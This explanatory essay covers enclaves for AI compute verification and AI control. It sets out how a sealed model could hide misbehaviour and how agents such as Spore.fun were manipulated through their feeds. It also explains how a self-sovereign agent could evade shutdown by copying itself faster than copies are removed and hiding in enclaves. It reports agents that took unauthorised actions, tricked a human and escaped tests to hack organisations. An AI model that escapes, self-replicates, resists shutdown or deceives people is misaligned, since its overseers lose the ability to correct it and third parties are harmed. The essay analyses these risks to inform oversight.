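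In a memory challenge, the inspector has a chip run a quick calculation with the declared weights. A chip that had to fetch the weights from elsewhere would respond too late, so a timely response helps to show that the declared model is occupying the memory, which leaves less room for anything else.

For recomputation, the inspector randomly samples the data centre's encrypted traffic as it passes through a gateway. The company has to show that the sampled traffic belongs to a job it declared earlier, and a cryptographic commitment stops it from adding the job to its list afterwards. The company then reruns the job in an enclave to confirm the result, so the inspector sees neither the model nor the user's data. Because the inspector samples the traffic rather than the company's list, the method can also uncover undeclared jobs, as long as they use the gateway.

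None of these methods is precise enough by itself, so it makes sense to use several together. A company hiding a large job would then have to make its counters, electricity use, traffic and memory all fit the same false account.

Countries that distrust each other's chipmakers may not accept evidence signed with a chipmaker's key. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the only components both sides have to trust are analogue ones simple enough to inspect. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic. The design replaces attestation with repeated recomputation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, and zero-knowledge proofs could replace the recomputation if they become fast enough.

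This avoids relying on the chipmaker's keys but requires inspectors and equipment at every site, whereas attestation works over the internet. According to Gloria Z, researchers have tested enclave-based verification with a small model on an ordinary processor, but not with the largest models or in a working data centre.

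## Malicious enclave code compared with a misbehaving AI model

Most of the monitors described so far look for misuse by people or cheating by companies, but a model may also misbehave without anyone telling it to. AI control means safety measures that are meant to work even if the AI model is trying to defeat them. SGX-ROP gives people who work on control a reason to be wary of enclaves, and their worry amounts to a short argument:

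1. The host cannot see inside an enclave.
2. Whatever is inside may be hostile.
3. It can affect things outside.
4. Sealing an AI model therefore gives its misbehaviour a hiding place.

All of this was true of the enclave in the SGX-ROP experiment. It is less true of a sealed AI model, and how much less depends on who runs the model and what it is connected to.

### What the host and the developer can see

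The first premise holds for the host of a sealed model. But the developer, not the host, is usually responsible for how a model behaves, and the developer normally has a readable copy of the weights.

A model's misbehaviour mostly shows in what it does, so the developer also needs to see the model's conversations and actions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two forms of confidential inference, one that hides the model and one that hides users' data. A company can use either or both.

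| What the enclave hides | Can the developer study the weights? | Can the developer read conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from the cloud company | Yes, in its own copy | Yes, if its software records them |
| Users' data, from everyone else | Yes | No, though a monitor inside an enclave can |
| The model, even from its owner | Only through approved programs | Yes, unless the enclave hides users' data too |

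A developer that hides its weights only from the cloud company can therefore watch the model as closely as before. It would lose much of its ability to notice misbehaviour if it promised never to read users' messages, whether or not the weights were secret.

Reading a model's weights also reveals less than reading malware. An analyst can work out what each instruction in a decrypted malware payload does, but a developer with all of a model's weights still cannot reliably predict what the model will do in a new situation, and learns much of this by testing. Sealing a model in an enclave therefore conceals less than sealing malware in one.

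### Where the hostility comes from

The attacker whom Schwarz and colleagues described chooses an enclave to hide malware, writes its contents and decides when the attack begins.

A model's developer, not the model itself, writes or approves the loader, chooses the hardware and sets the conditions for key release, usually to protect the weights from theft. A sealed model from a known developer is therefore less suspicious than an enclave from an unknown source.

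An AI model may be dangerous even if nobody designed it to be, because training can produce unintended behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in tests and tried to trick a human into running malicious code, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. In July 2026, both companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Nothing indicates that enclaves were involved. People can also make a model hostile by planting a backdoor during training or feeding it misleading messages later.

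A deceptive model might resemble malware that waits for a signal, behaving well until it had an opportunity to do harm. But other people would have designed the system it ran in, and they could build in monitoring before the model ran. They would lose some of this advantage if AI agents began to rent servers and set up their own enclaves.

### How it reaches the outside

SGX-ROP used shared memory, which model weights cannot access. A model acts only through the software that handles its output, so it can send email, for example, only if someone has connected it to an email account.

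A list of a model's tools is therefore a better guide to the harm the model could do than a list of permitted calls is for an SGX enclave. But the list of tools can be long, because people routinely let AI agents edit files, run programs and use the internet. An agent with those permissions would have little need to attack another program's memory, whereas the enclave in the experiment had to take over its host to create one file.

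A model can also act through people. If it persuades someone to run a program, the program runs with that person's permissions. Separating the memory of two programs does not prevent this, whether the model runs inside or outside an enclave.

Sealing only partly hides a misbehaving model. The host can't see the model's calculations, but anyone who checks its output and the actions of its tools can still see the effects, so the danger is greatest when nobody checks them.

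### Which program, and what if it is hostile?

Attestation identifies which program is running, while control addresses the possibility that the program is hostile. If an approved model turns out to be deceptive, every attestation will still correctly confirm that that model is running.

Gloria Z gives examples of protection that does not depend on knowing the program. A robot that can lift only 5 kilograms, or move only 10 centimetres per second, is unlikely to injure anyone even if its safety training fails. A network cable cannot carry more data than its bandwidth allows, whatever software is running.

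Attestation can still support control, most usefully by confirming that the monitor, the software that restricts a model's tools, is running unaltered. A developer can then rely on those restrictions without assuming that the model is honest. People still have to trust the monitor, but it is usually a much smaller program that they can read.

### How sealing helps against theft and copying

A developer's control measures work only where its own software runs. They would not apply to a stolen copy of the weights, or to a copy that the model made on another computer.

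Sealing makes both kinds of copying harder, which makes it harder for the model to escape. If the developer can still read the model's output, sealing hides little that the developer needs to see, so it probably improves control more than it harms it.

Sealing helps less if the model can run code in the enclave that holds its weights, because the model is then better placed than an outside thief to attack the loader. This is a good reason to run an agent's tools in a separate enclave. Sealing also cannot protect weights that the developer has already published.

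### Three cases

| | Hostile vendor's enclave on a user's computer | Developer's model on an untrusted cloud | Agent that no operator can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under suspicion | The vendor | The cloud company and, for AI control, the model | The agent and anyone who can influence it |
| Who can examine the contents | The vendor | The developer | Anyone, if the code is public, but nobody can read its keys |
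| How it acts outside | Through the host program's memory | Through the tools the developer provides | Through its money and online accounts |
| Who can stop it | The user | The developer and the cloud company | Whoever supplies its computing or other services |

#### A hostile vendor's enclave

SGX-ROP tested this situation, and the argument that an enclave can hide malicious code applies in full. Only the vendor can explain what is in the enclave, and the vendor has a strong incentive to lie.

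Putting an AI model in the enclave would change little, because the vendor's loader could attack the host program whatever the model was. The user should respond as they would to any other hostile enclave, by refusing to run it, confining it or terminating it.

#### A developer's model on an untrusted cloud

In this case the enclave hides the model mainly from the party the developer distrusts. The developer can look for misbehaviour much as it would on its own servers, unless it has also promised to keep users' conversations private from itself.

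Both the developer and the cloud company can stop the model. The developer can shut down its service and refuse to release the key again. The cloud company's staff can usually shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, even when they cannot read its data, using administrative tools that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a control plane. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention restricting access to these tools as an extra safeguard for confidentiality.

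Restricting administrators in this way prevents a dishonest one from weakening the model's security settings, but it could also remove a way to stop the model in an emergency. A sensible restriction would take away their power to duplicate or reconfigure the service but let them switch it off.

The cloud company is in a harder position if the model harms someone else, for example if an agent on its servers attacks another company's website. The cloud company can cut off the traffic, but it cannot tell whether a user ordered the attack, an outsider manipulated the agent or the model acted without instructions. It has to ask the developer, and the developer may not know either if it keeps no record of conversations.

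#### An agent that no operator can alter

Some developers use enclaves to lock themselves out of an AI agent's accounts. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with exclusive control of an account on the social network X and an Ethereum wallet. Secure hardware holds the main password and the wallet's private key. The developers wanted to prove that the agent was autonomous, which was not possible with earlier agents such as Truth Terminal.

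Attestation has an unusual use here, which is to assure the public that the developer cannot interfere. Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed developers, founders and other experts for *Trustless Autonomy* (2025) and found that supporters wanted to trust machines over people in roles open to corruption or human error. But language models also make mistakes, and malicious instructions can manipulate them. An enclave that blocks dishonest operators also prevents an honest operator from correcting the agent.

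The best-documented experiment is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched in December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied its agents' posts and transactions and interviewed two of the developers. Each agent runs in an enclave, issues its own cryptocurrency token and uses the proceeds to rent computing power. If the token reaches a total value of $500,000, the agent can create offspring with slightly different settings. If it fails to do so within a set time, such as 14 days, it must destroy itself.

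The experiment produced 13 descendants. By May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

The enclaves protected the agents' keys but did not stop people from influencing the agents. Each agent stored the messages it received on X, and these affected its later posts, so trolls could repeat an insult until the agent adopted it. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that attackers had flooded an agent's feed with posts about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. Attestation would not have revealed this, because the attackers used the channel the agent was meant to learn from.

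### Who can still shut such an agent down?

Published accounts of Spore.fun differ on whether its developers can terminate agents. In their 2025 study, Hu and Rong report that the developers had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. An interviewee who worked on Spore.fun told Hu and colleagues that the server automatically stops running an agent if the total value of the agent's token falls for two weeks. But Hu and Rong (2026) state in *Sovereign Agents* that "even the original developers cannot terminate agents or access their private keys".

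The earlier account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with people who built the system. *Sovereign Agents* is mainly a theoretical paper, and its description of Spore.fun does not mention the switch. The developers may have removed the switch since, or the later statement may confuse the power to read an agent's keys with the power to stop the server. An enclave can keep developers from reading the keys, but they do not need the keys to stop the server.

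Several other parties could also stop an agent or make it much less effective.

| Who | What they can do | How the agent might survive |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of the machine | Switch it off, or end the rental when the money runs out | By moving to another supplier |
| The company that provides the AI model | Close the agent's account | By using a model that anyone can download |
| X | Suspend the agent or limit its posts | By keeping its wallet and finding another audience |
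| Traders | Stop buying its token | By finding another source of income |

Platform rules and dependence on outside services are real constraints on AI agents. In 2025, X limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools and banned "inauthentic" accounts. In a small interview study by Hu and colleagues, three people who work with AI agents said that removing support such as data feeds or access to online services could deactivate an agent, and one thought that most current agents would collapse without it.

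#### Survival by copying

An agent could become harder to stop by running many copies of itself with different suppliers. The definition of a self-sovereign agent in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does not require an enclave. The agent must work without human supervision, cover its own costs, be able to move or copy itself between machines, and adapt to changing conditions.

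To pay its own way, the agent needs an expected revenue, E[*R*], that at least covers its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(payments) + *C*(retries)

The costs are for running the AI model, using outside tools, renting computers, making payments and repeating failed work. To survive attempts to remove it, the agent must also start working copies faster than other people shut them down:

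rate of new copies > rate of removals

If the authorities remove ten copies a day, for example, the agent has to start more than ten a day to keep growing.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, but agents have become much more capable since then. They add that most existing agents of this kind have a single source of income, usually issuing tokens, which a platform could end by changing its rules.

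Sealed weights would make this kind of survival harder. An agent that relied on a commercial developer's sealed model could copy its program and memory to a new server, but not the model. It would still need an account with the developer, and the developer could close that account. An agent that used a downloadable model would not depend on such an account.

Putting the agent itself in an enclave, by contrast, makes copies harder to find. If a court ordered the removal of every copy of a harmful agent, a supplier willing to comply might not know which enclaves to stop. It might have to stop every enclave that used the same loader or make customers disclose what they were running. Of the three cases involving enclaves, in this one a misbehaving AI model could most closely resemble the malware Rutkowska imagined.

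#### Deciding in advance who can stop it

A way to stop an agent is easier to provide before launch than to find afterwards. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside an enclave unless the developer builds one in. But a switch that the developer controls restores the human power that such projects are meant to remove.

Another interviewee suggested a group that could jointly approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it. This seems a reasonable compromise, because no single person could take over the agent, but the group could act in an emergency. A group is also less likely than one owner to lose interest or die, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents that outlive the people they work for. Stopping one copy may not be enough, because it is technically hard to prove that an agent will never start again.

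Qu and colleagues suggest legal powers to freeze or seize an agent's funds, and continuing liability for people who help deploy it or profit from it. Money is a good target because an agent that cannot pay for computing has to stop. But if only the enclave holds the key to the agent's cryptocurrency wallet, a court cannot order a bank to freeze the funds. It might have more success with orders to the companies that exchange the agent's cryptocurrency for ordinary money or rent computers to it.
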